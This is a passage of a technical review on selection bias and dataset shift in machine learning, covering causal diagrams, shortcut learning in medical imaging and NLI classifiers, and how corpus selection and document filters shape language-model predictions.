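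Pearl and Bareinboim represent such knowledge in "selection diagrams", where S marks a mechanism that may differ between populations. An arrow from S to age means that the two cities have different age distributions. In the diagrams of selection bias described earlier, S instead records entry into the dataset, and an arrow from age to S means that age affects who enters. No arrows enter the S of a selection diagram, so it can't be a collider, as the other S can. Castro and colleagues use the marker D for the same purpose as Pearl and Bareinboim's S, which avoids confusing the two meanings.

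Pearl and Bareinboim explicitly leave sampling bias aside. Pearl's *Generalizing Experimental Findings* (2015) compares transportability with selection bias. In transportability, the experiment covers one population and the question is about another, while in selection bias the experiment covers only the selected part of the population in question. Pearl shows that the same algorithm can solve both problems when their diagrams have the same structure. He also warns that making two datasets look alike isn't enough to generalise between them, since the same difference may require an adjustment under one diagram and none under another.

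### Shifts in medical imaging

Castro and colleagues used these ideas to classify dataset shifts in medical imaging. They add the patient's true anatomy to the diagram as an unobserved variable, because a scan measures it imperfectly. Without that variable, a shift to older patients and a switch to a new scanner would both appear only as a change in the images.

| Type of shift | General name | Prediction | What differs | Remedy |
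|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Covariate shift | Causal | Patients' anatomy, for example because of age | None if the model is flexible enough and training covered such patients; otherwise reweighting may help |
| Annotation | Concept shift | Causal | How annotators label the same image | Relabelling or calibrating labels |
| Prevalence | Label shift | Anticausal | How common each diagnosis is | Adjusting for the true rates |
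| Manifestation | Conditional shift | Anticausal | How a disease alters the anatomy | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Domain shift | Either | How the equipment turns anatomy into an image | Aligning and standardising images |

Several of these shifts can occur together. In one of the paper's examples, a model is trained on radiologists' outlines of brain tumours. The training scans come from a powerful research scanner and are mostly of older patients, but the hospital that uses the model has weaker scanners and younger patients. The change in scanners is acquisition shift, and the change in age is population shift. The prediction is causal, from scan to outline, because the radiologists drew the outlines by looking at the scans. The model therefore learns how they draw outlines, not where the tumour really ends.

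Castro and colleagues use "dataset shift" only for differences between datasets that have outside causes, and treat selection, which depends on the examples themselves, as a separate process. They distinguish four kinds of selection. Random selection is harmless. Selection on the image alone acts like population or acquisition shift, and by the recoverability theorem it preserves P(Y|X). Selection on the label alone acts like prevalence shift. Selection on both can create a spurious association between image and label, as with Berkson's hospital patients.

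Developers may cause some of this selection bias. To train a model that outlines tumours, they often cut scans into small patches and use only those that contain some tumour, which makes tumours look far more common than they are. Doctors can also cause it, because patients usually have a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions doesn't represent skin lesions in general. This is input-only selection if the suspicion came only from the photograph, but if it also came from the patient's history, the selection can be label-dependent, as in the earlier X-ray example.

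### The same correlation from two sources

The classification suggests that developers need to know how a correlation arose before they correct for it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proves a precise version of this for models that should ignore some trait, Z. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z, and whatever in the input depends on it, never changes the prediction. For instance, a model that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful might need to ignore whether the review is positive.

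Nobody can observe the same review written with a different sentiment and everything else unchanged. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every counterfactually invariant model must meet in ordinary data:

| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | Confounding | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Text causes label | Selection | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
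| Label causes text | Either | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

When the text causes the label, the condition for selection also requires the association to be "purely spurious". This means that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text gives no more information about the label.

The conditions follow from the paths in each diagram. Let W be the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, such as how detailed a review is. When the text causes the label, W affects the label Y. Under confounding, a hidden common cause also affects both Y and Z, which makes Y a collider on the path from W to Z, so W and Z are independent until someone conditions on Y. Under selection, Y and Z both affect whether a review enters the dataset. The dataset contains only selected reviews, which opens the path between W and Z, and conditioning on Y closes it. When the label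 causes the text, Y is on the path from W to Z but isn't a collider, so conditioning on Y closes the path under both confounding and selection.

A small example shows why the same correlation can need different corrections. Suppose that a review's level of detail affects whether readers find it helpful, but its sentiment does not. One dataset has 200 positive book reviews and 200 negative shoe reviews, and half of each are detailed. Book buyers mark 90 per cent of detailed reviews and 50 per cent of brief ones as helpful, while shoe buyers mark 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The type of product is a confounder because it affects both the sentiment of a review and whether readers find it helpful.

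The other dataset comes from 800 reviews of one product, divided evenly between positive and negative and between detailed and brief. Readers mark 70 per cent of the detailed reviews and 30 per cent of the brief ones as helpful, regardless of sentiment. A filter then keeps 70 per cent of the reviews that are either positive and helpful or negative and unhelpful, and 30 per cent of the others.

| | Confounded data | Selected data |
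|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews marked helpful | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Negative reviews marked helpful | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Detailed, among positive reviews | 50% | 58% |
| Detailed, among negative reviews | 50% | 42% |
| Detailed, among helpful positive reviews | 64% | 70% |
| Detailed, among helpful negative reviews | 83% | 70% |

Sentiment and helpfulness have the same association in the confounded and selected datasets. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review ignores sentiment, as its developers want. In the confounded data, it makes this prediction equally often for positive and negative reviews overall, but at different rates among helpful reviews. In the selected data, the rates differ overall but are equal among helpful reviews. A developer who enforced equal rates among helpful reviews in the confounded data, or overall in the selected data, would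 therefore penalise the model they want.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. They added a penalty to the training objective that grew the more the model violated one of the conditions. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in the reviews so that they carried an irrelevant signal correlated with the score. The score causes the text here, since people write a review to explain it. When they reversed the signal, the model trained with the penalty that matches this causal direction changed its prediction for 1.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 2.8 per cent for the best model trained with the other penalty.

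They also trained models on data in which sentiment and the label agreed in only 30 per cent of reviews, and tested them at other levels of agreement. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance when agreement rose to 80 per cent. The penalty that matched the diagram gave the best results on new data, but lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. In the anticausal case, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

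These experiments support the general claim that the causal diagram matters, but they don't isolate the difference between confounding and selection. The researchers created the association by confounding when the text caused the label, and by selection when the label caused the text, so the causal direction and the source of the association changed together. For text that causes its label, only the proof supports the contrast between confounding and selection.

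A model can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns whole distributions, and the prediction for an individual review can still change when Z changes. The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z, apart from the paths in the diagram. If a common cause links them, the penalty removes useful information.

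### Variables for text and images

Researchers can draw causal diagrams for text and images even though neither has an agreed set of causal variables. Epidemiologists can draw smoking and cancer as separate points in a diagram, but nobody has a complete list of what affects a paragraph, and a single pixel has little meaning of its own. Veitch and colleagues accept that listing every relevant property of a text, such as its topic, tone and quality, would be hopeless, but they argue that the list is unnecessary. They divide the text only by how its parts relate to Y and Z, without having to say which words belong to which part. Castro and colleagues likewise treat a whole scan as one variable and work out the arrows from records of how people collected and labelled it.

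This answers the objection for a classifier with a clear label and a known unwanted trait. Someone still has to name the trait and measure it, or find a substitute, as Veitch and colleagues did when they used star ratings for sentiment. A trait that nobody has thought of can't appear in the diagram. The causal direction may also be unclear. For example, Castro and colleagues note that labels taken from radiologists' reports seem to be caused by the scans but may also draw on blood tests. Veitch and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend their method to tasks such as question answering. Language models pose a similar difficulty, because the next word they learn to predict depends on the earlier words and also on the intentions that shaped those words.

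### Recent work

Researchers don't agree on what to call selection bias. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) the same. This is covariate shift, which covers selection that depends only on the input but not selection that depends on the label. The survey lists spurious correlation as a separate category, yet notes that it can generally be seen as a result of changing the proportions of different groups. In its example, most pictures of waterbirds in the training data have water in the background. Changing that proportion changes the relation between the background and the label, even though the correct label for any given picture stays the same.

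The survey links each kind of shift to problems in AI safety. It connects changes in the environment to fairness between groups and to inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. It also describes data pruning, in which developers train on a small part of a dataset to save computing power, as the reverse of correcting for selection bias. A developer correcting for bias starts with a selected dataset and tries to make a model work on the whole population, while a developer pruning data chooses the selection. Liu and colleagues define pruning as a choice based on the inputs alone, but some of the methods they list score examples by their gradients, which measure how much an example would change the model. In ordinary supervised training, gradients also depend on the label, so the choice of examples can too.

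Others have applied the independence conditions to newer models. *When Prompts Interact* (2026) aims for predictions that are independent of a confounder given the label, the condition for anticausal data. Its method adds and subtracts "soft prompts" (trained numerical inputs) to remove the confounder's influence, without changing the language model's own parameters.

Like the tests of recoverability, these methods need someone to supply the diagram. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical images, explains that developers can check a diagram against the independences it implies, but several diagrams may pass. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to learn the diagram from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Its method considers three possible diagrams, each with its own independence condition, and gives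 more weight to the condition that a model can meet while still predicting well. The idea is that enforcing a wrong condition forces the model to discard useful information. The method identified the true diagram in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

Their conditions resemble those of Veitch and colleagues, but concern the environment instead of an unwanted trait. Veitch and colleagues had warned against treating the two as the same. For example, a model may need to ignore a review's sentiment even though there is no reason for the quality of reviews to be the same on every website. The method also needs environments that differ in enough ways to tell the diagrams apart. Since none of its three diagrams contains a selection variable, it isn't designed to find out whether a correlation came from confounding or selection.

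## Do shortcuts in trained classifiers come from selection?

Researchers have found shortcuts in many image and text classifiers, but finding one doesn't show where the association behind it came from. Selection can create the association, but so can doctors' treatment decisions or ordinary writing habits. The evidence for selection is strongest when we know how the examples entered the dataset.

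### Annotators who reject examples

Paid annotators write or label the examples in many text datasets. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) modelled how annotators' choices could link single words to labels. They start from a strict standard under which no word should give any information about the label by itself in a task meant to test language understanding. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic film review or after "not", so a competent reader judges the whole text. If there are two equally common labels, P(label|word) should be 1/2 for every word.

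In the model, an annotator draws an example from a population that meets the standard. If the word appears with the unexpected label, such as "amazing" in a negative review, the annotator rejects the example with probability r and draws again. The annotator keeps all other examples.

Let f be the share of the population that contains the word. Half of those examples have the expected label, so a draw has both the word and the expected label with probability f/2. A draw leads to a rejection with probability fr/2, after which the process starts afresh. If Q is the probability that the example finally kept has the word and the expected label, then Q = f/2 + (fr/2)Q, which gives Q = f/(2 − fr). The same reasoning gives (2f − fr)/(2 − fr) as the probability that the kept example has the word at all. Dividing the first result by the second leaves

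P(label|word) = 1/(2 − r)

The word's frequency cancels out, so the bias is the same for rare and common words. The odds-ratio formula for selection is consistent with this result. Selection lowers only one of the four keep rates, from 1 to 1 − r, so the odds ratio between word and label rises from 1 to 1/(1 − r).

| Probability of rejection, r | Share of kept examples with the word that have the expected label | Odds ratio |
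|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 10 |

More data from the same annotators doesn't remove the bias. Random variation in the observed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples containing the word, but the share settles at 1/(2 − r) instead of 1/2. A larger dataset only makes weak biases easier to detect. At a threshold of two standard errors, a share must exceed 60 per cent to stand out among 100 examples but only 51 per cent among 10,000. An r of 0.1 gives a share of 53 per cent, which would look like chance in the smaller sample and like a clear pattern in the larger one. A test set from the same annotators would have the same bias, so a model could improve its score by using the word.

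Gardner and colleagues looked for such patterns in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For each of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, they tested whether each label appeared one-third of the time, as the standard requires for three labels. Even at a significance level of 0.01, corrected for 28,000 tests, a very large number of words failed. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "person" with entailment, and "vacation" and "competition" with neutral. Some of the strongest statistical evidence was for common words with only slight biases, such as "for" and "to".

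Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these associations by giving single words to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically with the 50 least. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for entailment in RTE, an inference dataset with about a hundredth as much data. They think the amount of data is the likely reason, but they also used a different model, RoBERTa, for RTE. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

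These results show that the associations exist and that a model learned some of them, but not that annotators rejected anything. Any share between one-half and 1 corresponds to some value of r, so the formula fits whatever caused the association. Gardner and colleagues use rejection to approximate the outcome of human bias, not to describe how annotators think. SNLI's annotators wrote sentences to fit a requested label, and someone asked for a contradiction may think of "nobody" first. If the task's instructions prompted the same wording from everyone, the association would come from a shared source. Hiring more annotators would average out individual habits but not shared ones.

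Gardner and colleagues classify the difference between their biased and unbiased data as covariate shift. The whole text determines the label, as it does in the filtered restaurant reviews, so rejection is input-only selection for a model that reads the full text. It still distorts the relation between the label and a single word.

### Correlation and sensitivity

The standard behind this analysis treats every correlation between a word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that two properties are easily confused: whether a feature is correlated with the label, and whether changing the feature would change the label. A feature can have either property without the other.

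His example uses restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was not too greasy". Suppose 80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive and 80 per cent of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the reviewer's sentiment. A model that relied on the word would fail wherever people preferred sushi.

Now suppose reviewers use negation half the time. Positive reviews are evenly divided between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" is correlated with the label, so both words meet the standard. Yet adding or removing the negation reverses the sentiment of any of these reviews, and so does swapping the adjective.

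The standard also fails under conditions that nobody would call biased. If the same reviewers used negation only 10 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of reviews containing "delicious" would be positive. Rejection with an r of 0.9 would produce nearly the same share, but in this case no reviews were rejected. Eisenstein shows that meeting the standard for every word requires an exact balance at each point where the wording can vary, so realistic language almost never meets it.

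Gardner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that "amazing" indicates a positive film review and that a model built only to classify reviews would benefit from using it, but they consider relying on it a flaw when the aim is to test understanding. The disagreement matters for selection because their statistical test would flag both "pizza" and "delicious". Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that correlate with the label but don't affect it, and argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

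His criterion doesn't settle every case. Researchers worried about negation words because these words predicted contradiction in inference datasets, where a model is supposed to compare two sentences. In the restaurant example, neither correlation nor sensitivity distinguishes negation from the adjective, so neither gives a reason to remove one association and keep the other.

### X-ray models that learned the source

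Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 provide better evidence of selection because we know where their training images came from. Early in the pandemic, many developers combined images of infected patients from one collection with images of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar models to find out what such models learn.

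| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408 images of 262 patients, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, from one US hospital |
| Second dataset | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia |

The researchers filtered these collections by X-ray angle before training. Models trained on the first dataset performed well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the second. The researchers had expected the second dataset to be safer because its images came from one region, but models trained on it also did much worse on outside images.

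The researchers then edited individual X-rays. Technicians put a marker on an image to show the patient's left or right side, and the marker style differed between the collections. Swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images divided the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the infected patient and multiplied them by about a million for the uninfected one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's odds as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the infected group, multiplied the odds by about 700.

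The researchers tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models did no better on outside images. They also checked whether the drop came from a difference in labels, since published images probably show visible disease more often than images of people who merely tested positive. The drop persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

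DeGrave and colleagues call the problem confounding because the source affects an image's appearance and, in the combined data, also determines its label. It is also an extreme case of label-dependent selection. Whether an image entered the first dataset depended on both its source and whether the patient was infected, and images of infected patients at the US hospital were never included. In the odds-ratio formula, two of the four keep rates are zero, which puts a zero in the correction factor's denominator, so no reweighting of the images could correct the bias. A model could therefore learn that the hospital's marker ruled out COVID-19, although patients X-rayed there during the pandemic might well have had it.

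Some of the shortcuts also worked outside the training data. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in both datasets, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both. A model could use such features to do well at a new hospital, so a good result there wouldn't prove that it was detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

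Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and found that changing the architecture had little effect on the problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped the images to the lungs and removed several known differences between sources, but their models still used cues to the source. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can be enough of a cue. Removing visible markers therefore doesn't remove the association between source and label. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute images of both infected and uninfected patients, so that all four combinations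 of source and label have a chance of entering the data.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Another well-known medical failure has a different cause. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana (2017) recounts, a rule-based system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate.

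Suppose 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but the hospital gives them intensive care and only 5 per cent die. Among other patients, who receive ordinary care, 10 per cent die. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly learn that asthmatic patients die half as often as others. If doctors then used its predictions to send asthmatic patients home, their death rate would rise to 20 per cent.

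The causal diagram here is asthma → treatment → survival, and it needs no selection variable. Even with records of every pneumonia patient in the country, a model would learn the same rule as long as doctors kept treating asthma the same way. The model predicts who dies under current care, but the decision to send someone home depends on what would happen under different care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model suits health insurers but needs correcting before it is used to guide treatment. The model he describes also gave lower risks to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease.

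Selection may still have contributed. Caruana notes that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, so hospital records might include milder cases of pneumonia among them than among others. Asthma and severe illness would then both lead people to attend, making attendance a collider. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, warn that this can happen in any study of hospital records, since people who don't seek care have no record. Recording each patient's treatment would help to measure its effect, but detecting the selection would require information about people who stayed at home.

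The researchers noticed the asthma rule because people could read the rule-based system's output. Neural networks were more accurate, but the team judged them unsafe for patients and chose logistic regression instead.

### Why a classifier uses a feature it doesn't need

Selection can explain how an association enters the data, but not why a classifier uses it when the intended feature is enough. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier could still identify the animal in every picture by its shape alone.

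One explanation for shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that are simpler to learn. If a single threshold on colour separates grass from sand, while telling cows from camels by shape requires a complicated rule, the network may learn to use colour. Another explanation is that the intended feature, here the animal's shape, is sometimes unclear, and the background then provides information that the shape doesn't.

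Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that classifiers can rely on the extra feature even when neither explanation applies. In their tasks, the intended feature always determines the label through a simple linear rule, while the extra feature is sometimes wrong. They identified two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

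The geometric skew concerns how hard it is to separate the examples. Suppose a linear classifier must get every training example right by a margin of at least 1, using the smallest possible weights. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples required larger weights, they suspect because larger samples contain more hard cases. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many typical pictures and relying on shape only as much as it needs to get the few exceptions right.

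Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1

When exceptions are so rare that ρ is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Changing a typical picture's background then reduces its margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier mislabels the picture if its margin was 1. When the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, ρ is 1 and the upper limit on w is zero.

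The statistical skew arises because training stops after a limited time. Let p be the share of examples in which the background matches the label. The first updates change the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero when p is 0.5 and 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later updates can remove this weight, but they become smaller as the classifier's errors shrink. In tasks without a geometric skew, the background's influence relative to shape declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000.

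To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with an extra feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new kind of example and leaves the geometry unchanged. Yet networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the extra feature than networks trained on equal numbers of each. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

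Selection can cause both skews by making exceptions rare. If annotators rejected nine out of ten mismatched examples, regardless of label, the remaining data would have the same 10 to 1 ratio. This would be input-only selection, because the shape would still determine every label. A network trained for a limited time might still rely on the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers don't rely on the extra feature in these tasks when neither skew is present. They don't claim this for more complicated tasks, where other failures occur. In one experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was green. They traced the drop to a hidden association between the animal and the difference between two colour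 channels. A developer who checked only whether tint predicted the label would have missed the problem.

### Which associations models use

Experiments published in August 2026 show that the strength of an association poorly predicts whether a model will use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked a language model to propose surface patterns in training texts and write a short program to check for each one. They kept patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier used a pattern, they had a language model remove the pattern from texts while preserving their meaning, then measured how the classifier's predictions changed. This tests the classifier's sensitivity directly instead of inferring it from a correlation.

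They trained BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, on MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, and then applied the method to them. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Both models used word overlap between the two sentences as a sign of entailment. Three patterns that BERT treated as signs of contradiction had no clear effect on RoBERTa. Neither model used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio with contradiction was 10. In the rejection model, an association that strong would require an r of 0.9.

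The results for film reviews support Eisenstein's distinction. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten words or patterns in each of two datasets that were strongly associated with sentiment, with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test 13 of the 20, and BERT used none of those 13 as a shortcut. Removing such a word while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. The researchers explain that reviewers express the label through words of praise or criticism, whereas word overlap is logically separate from whether one sentence entails another. They ran this test only once, on one model.

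A stronger model may avoid one shortcut but still use another. RoBERTa outperformed BERT on test sentences designed to make word overlap misleading, but in a dataset for detecting abusive online comments, both models used all ten patterns, six of which included words for demographic groups. Before any correction, RoBERTa also did slightly worse than BERT on the group of comments each model handled worst.

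Of 100 edits checked, 94 preserved the correct label, but an edit can also change other properties of a text. When several patterns appeared together, the method usually removed them all together, so it may overstate the effect of each. It also misses shortcuts based on tone or meaning that a simple program can't detect.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a dataset that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones to test reward models, which score AI systems' answers. In the safety part, phrases typical of apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In another part, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting. The researchers didn't test a reward model on these patterns, so the results show only what a model could exploit.

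Classifiers still often perform poorly on particular groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary neural network on intensive-care records. Its accuracy was 80.0 per cent on average but 72.1 per cent for the group, defined by race and gender, on which it did worst. Such a gap may come from a shortcut, but a model can also do badly on a group because it saw few examples of it.

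None of these recent experiments measures how many shortcuts selection creates. The ten patterns from MNLI were among the strongest the method found, so BERT's use of nine of them doesn't mean it uses 90 per cent of all such associations. UNMASK also starts from a finished dataset, so it can show that a classifier relies on negation, but not whether annotators avoided certain sentences, followed the same instructions or wrote as people usually do.

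## What does a filtered text corpus teach a language model?

Language models learn from text that has been through several rounds of selection. Editors decide which people get encyclopedia articles, crawlers reach some websites and miss others, and developers discard much of what the crawlers collect. To test whether this leaves false associations in a model, researchers can work out which association a particular kind of selection should create, then look for it in the model's predictions. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024) does this with gendered pronouns.

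### Dates, places and pronouns

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) explains selection bias with a guessing game. If someone asks for the gender of a random person born in 1801, we can do no better than chance. If the person also has a Wikipedia page, "man" is the better guess, because women then had less access to the recognition that leads to an article. That gap has narrowed, so date of birth is correlated with gender within Wikipedia, although it isn't in the population.

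In McMilin's causal diagram, W is a date or place, G is a person's gender, and both affect S, entry into the corpus. W also affects the text, X, and G affects the pronoun, Y. The sentence "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" contains nothing that indicates gender. McMilin calls such a task unspecified, because the text contains no cause of the right answer. The only path from text to pronoun is X ← W → S ← G → Y, and because S is a collider, this path is open only within the corpus. If the sentence mentions "the man", gender affects the text directly, and a model has a much better basis for predicting the pronoun.

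A toy model shows the difference. It draws G from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and W from one with a standard deviation of 5, and it keeps a case only if W + G, plus a little noise, exceeds 20. McMilin puts the share kept at about 5 per cent, though these settings imply nearer 4. In the unspecified task, X is W plus noise and Y is G plus noise. In the well-specified task, X also includes G, and Y also includes X. The settings imply these correlations:

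| | All cases | Kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| W and G | 0 | −0.69 |
| X and Y, unspecified task | 0 | −0.66 |
| X and Y, well-specified task | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The same selection creates a strong false association in the unspecified task but only weakens a real one in the well-specified task.

McMilin then tested language models ranging from BERT to GPT-3.5, using 60 simple sentences for each date. The sentences varied the verb and the stage of life but left out old age, because in many places old people are not evenly split between men and women. Other sentences named countries from the top and bottom of a ranking of gender equality. The BERT and GPT families generally associated gender with date and place in similar ways. In an earlier paper, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), female pronouns became more probable as the date got later,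 with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT-large and 0.76 for RoBERTa-large.

The number of parameters had little effect on the strength of the association, even though the largest model had over a thousand times as many as the smallest. We would expect this from the theory of selection, because a larger model only learns the selected data more precisely. Post-training, in which developers train a model further on example answers or human ratings, had a larger effect. Two other model families, BART and UL2, showed weaker associations. McMilin suggests that their more varied training tasks may be the reason, but these two families also differ from the others in architecture and data.

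These results support the diagram only indirectly, because McMilin assumed how selection worked and didn't measure it in any corpus. The results could have other causes. Older books often use "he" for people in general, which would link dates to pronouns without any selection. The diagram also doesn't guarantee an association between date and gender. If women had always been one-fifth as likely as men to get an article, five-sixths of the articles would be about men in every decade, and the date wouldn't predict gender. The explanation requires the gap to have narrowed over time, which is plausible and could have been checked by counting biographies.

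The 2022 workshop paper comes closest to providing a control. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not. McMilin added the names of Reddit forums to the test sentences, ordered by the share of their commenters who were women. The correlation between this order and female pronouns was 0.34 for RoBERTa and 0.05 for BERT. This suggests that the association came from the additional data, but it doesn't show that selection caused it, because some forum names, such as "nfl", are not gender-neutral, and a model could learn about them from ordinary text.

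The newest model McMilin tested was GPT-3.5, from 2022, so the tests don't show whether current models make the same associations.

### Finding sentences that have no right answer

The recoverability theorem implies that the true rate of each gender in these sentences can't be recovered from the corpus alone, because selection and pronoun remain dependent on each other even when the text is known. A developer can instead get the rate from an outside fact, that about half of all teenagers in 1953 were girls. But making the model choose every pronoun at random would cause errors in sentences where the text determines the gender, so the developer first has to separate those sentences from the ones where it doesn't.

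McMilin used the false association between dates and gender to detect sentences that leave a pronoun's gender unspecified. The method puts an early date and then a late date into the same sentence and measures how much the probability of a female pronoun changes. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, and changing the date moved the large RoBERTa model's prediction by 0.1 percentage points. When the sentence ended "would be on vacation next week", the pronoun referred to the doctor, whose gender the text doesn't give, and the prediction moved by 14 points. The method labels a sentence unspecified if the change exceeds half a point.

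McMilin tried this on 480 sentences about 60 occupations. The text determined the pronoun in only 120 of them, so a method that labelled every sentence unspecified would be right 75 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of sentence. RoBERTa correctly identified 79 per cent of the unspecified sentences and 89 per cent of the others, a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent. A version of GPT-3.5 did about as well, but GPT-3 scored only 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. *Selection Induced Collider Bias* (McMilin, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported an accuracy of over 90 per cent for RoBERTa.

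On simpler sentences that mentioned only one person, GPT-3.5 reached 96 per cent while RoBERTa fell to 57 per cent, and McMilin couldn't explain why some models did worse on the easier test. The method would work equally well if the link between dates and gender came from old-fashioned grammar, so its success is not evidence that selection was the cause.

### How a document filter changes the next word

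The selection McMilin described happened mostly before developers handled the text. Developers then add filters, which affect a language model differently from a classifier. The filter in the restaurant-review experiment was input-only for a classifier that read the whole review. A language model, however, learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each token is therefore the label in turn, and the input is only the text before it, called the prefix. A document filter's decision is based on the whole text, including tokens the model has yet to predict, so it depends on the label even when the prefix is known.

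Bayes' rule gives the effect exactly:

P(next | prefix, S=1) = P(next | prefix) × P(S=1 | prefix, next) / P(S=1 | prefix)

The fraction is the document's chance of passing the filter given the next token, divided by its chance without that information. It equals 1 only if knowing the next token doesn't change the chance.

Suppose that "pathogen" follows a certain prefix in 2 per cent of documents, and that a filter removes 60 per cent of those documents but only 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 documents, it keeps 8 of the 20 with "pathogen" and 931 of the remaining 980. A model trained on the kept documents learns a probability of 0.85 per cent instead of 2 per cent, even though the filter changed no sentence in them. The filter also makes words that were never on its list rarer if they tend to appear in the same documents as "pathogen".

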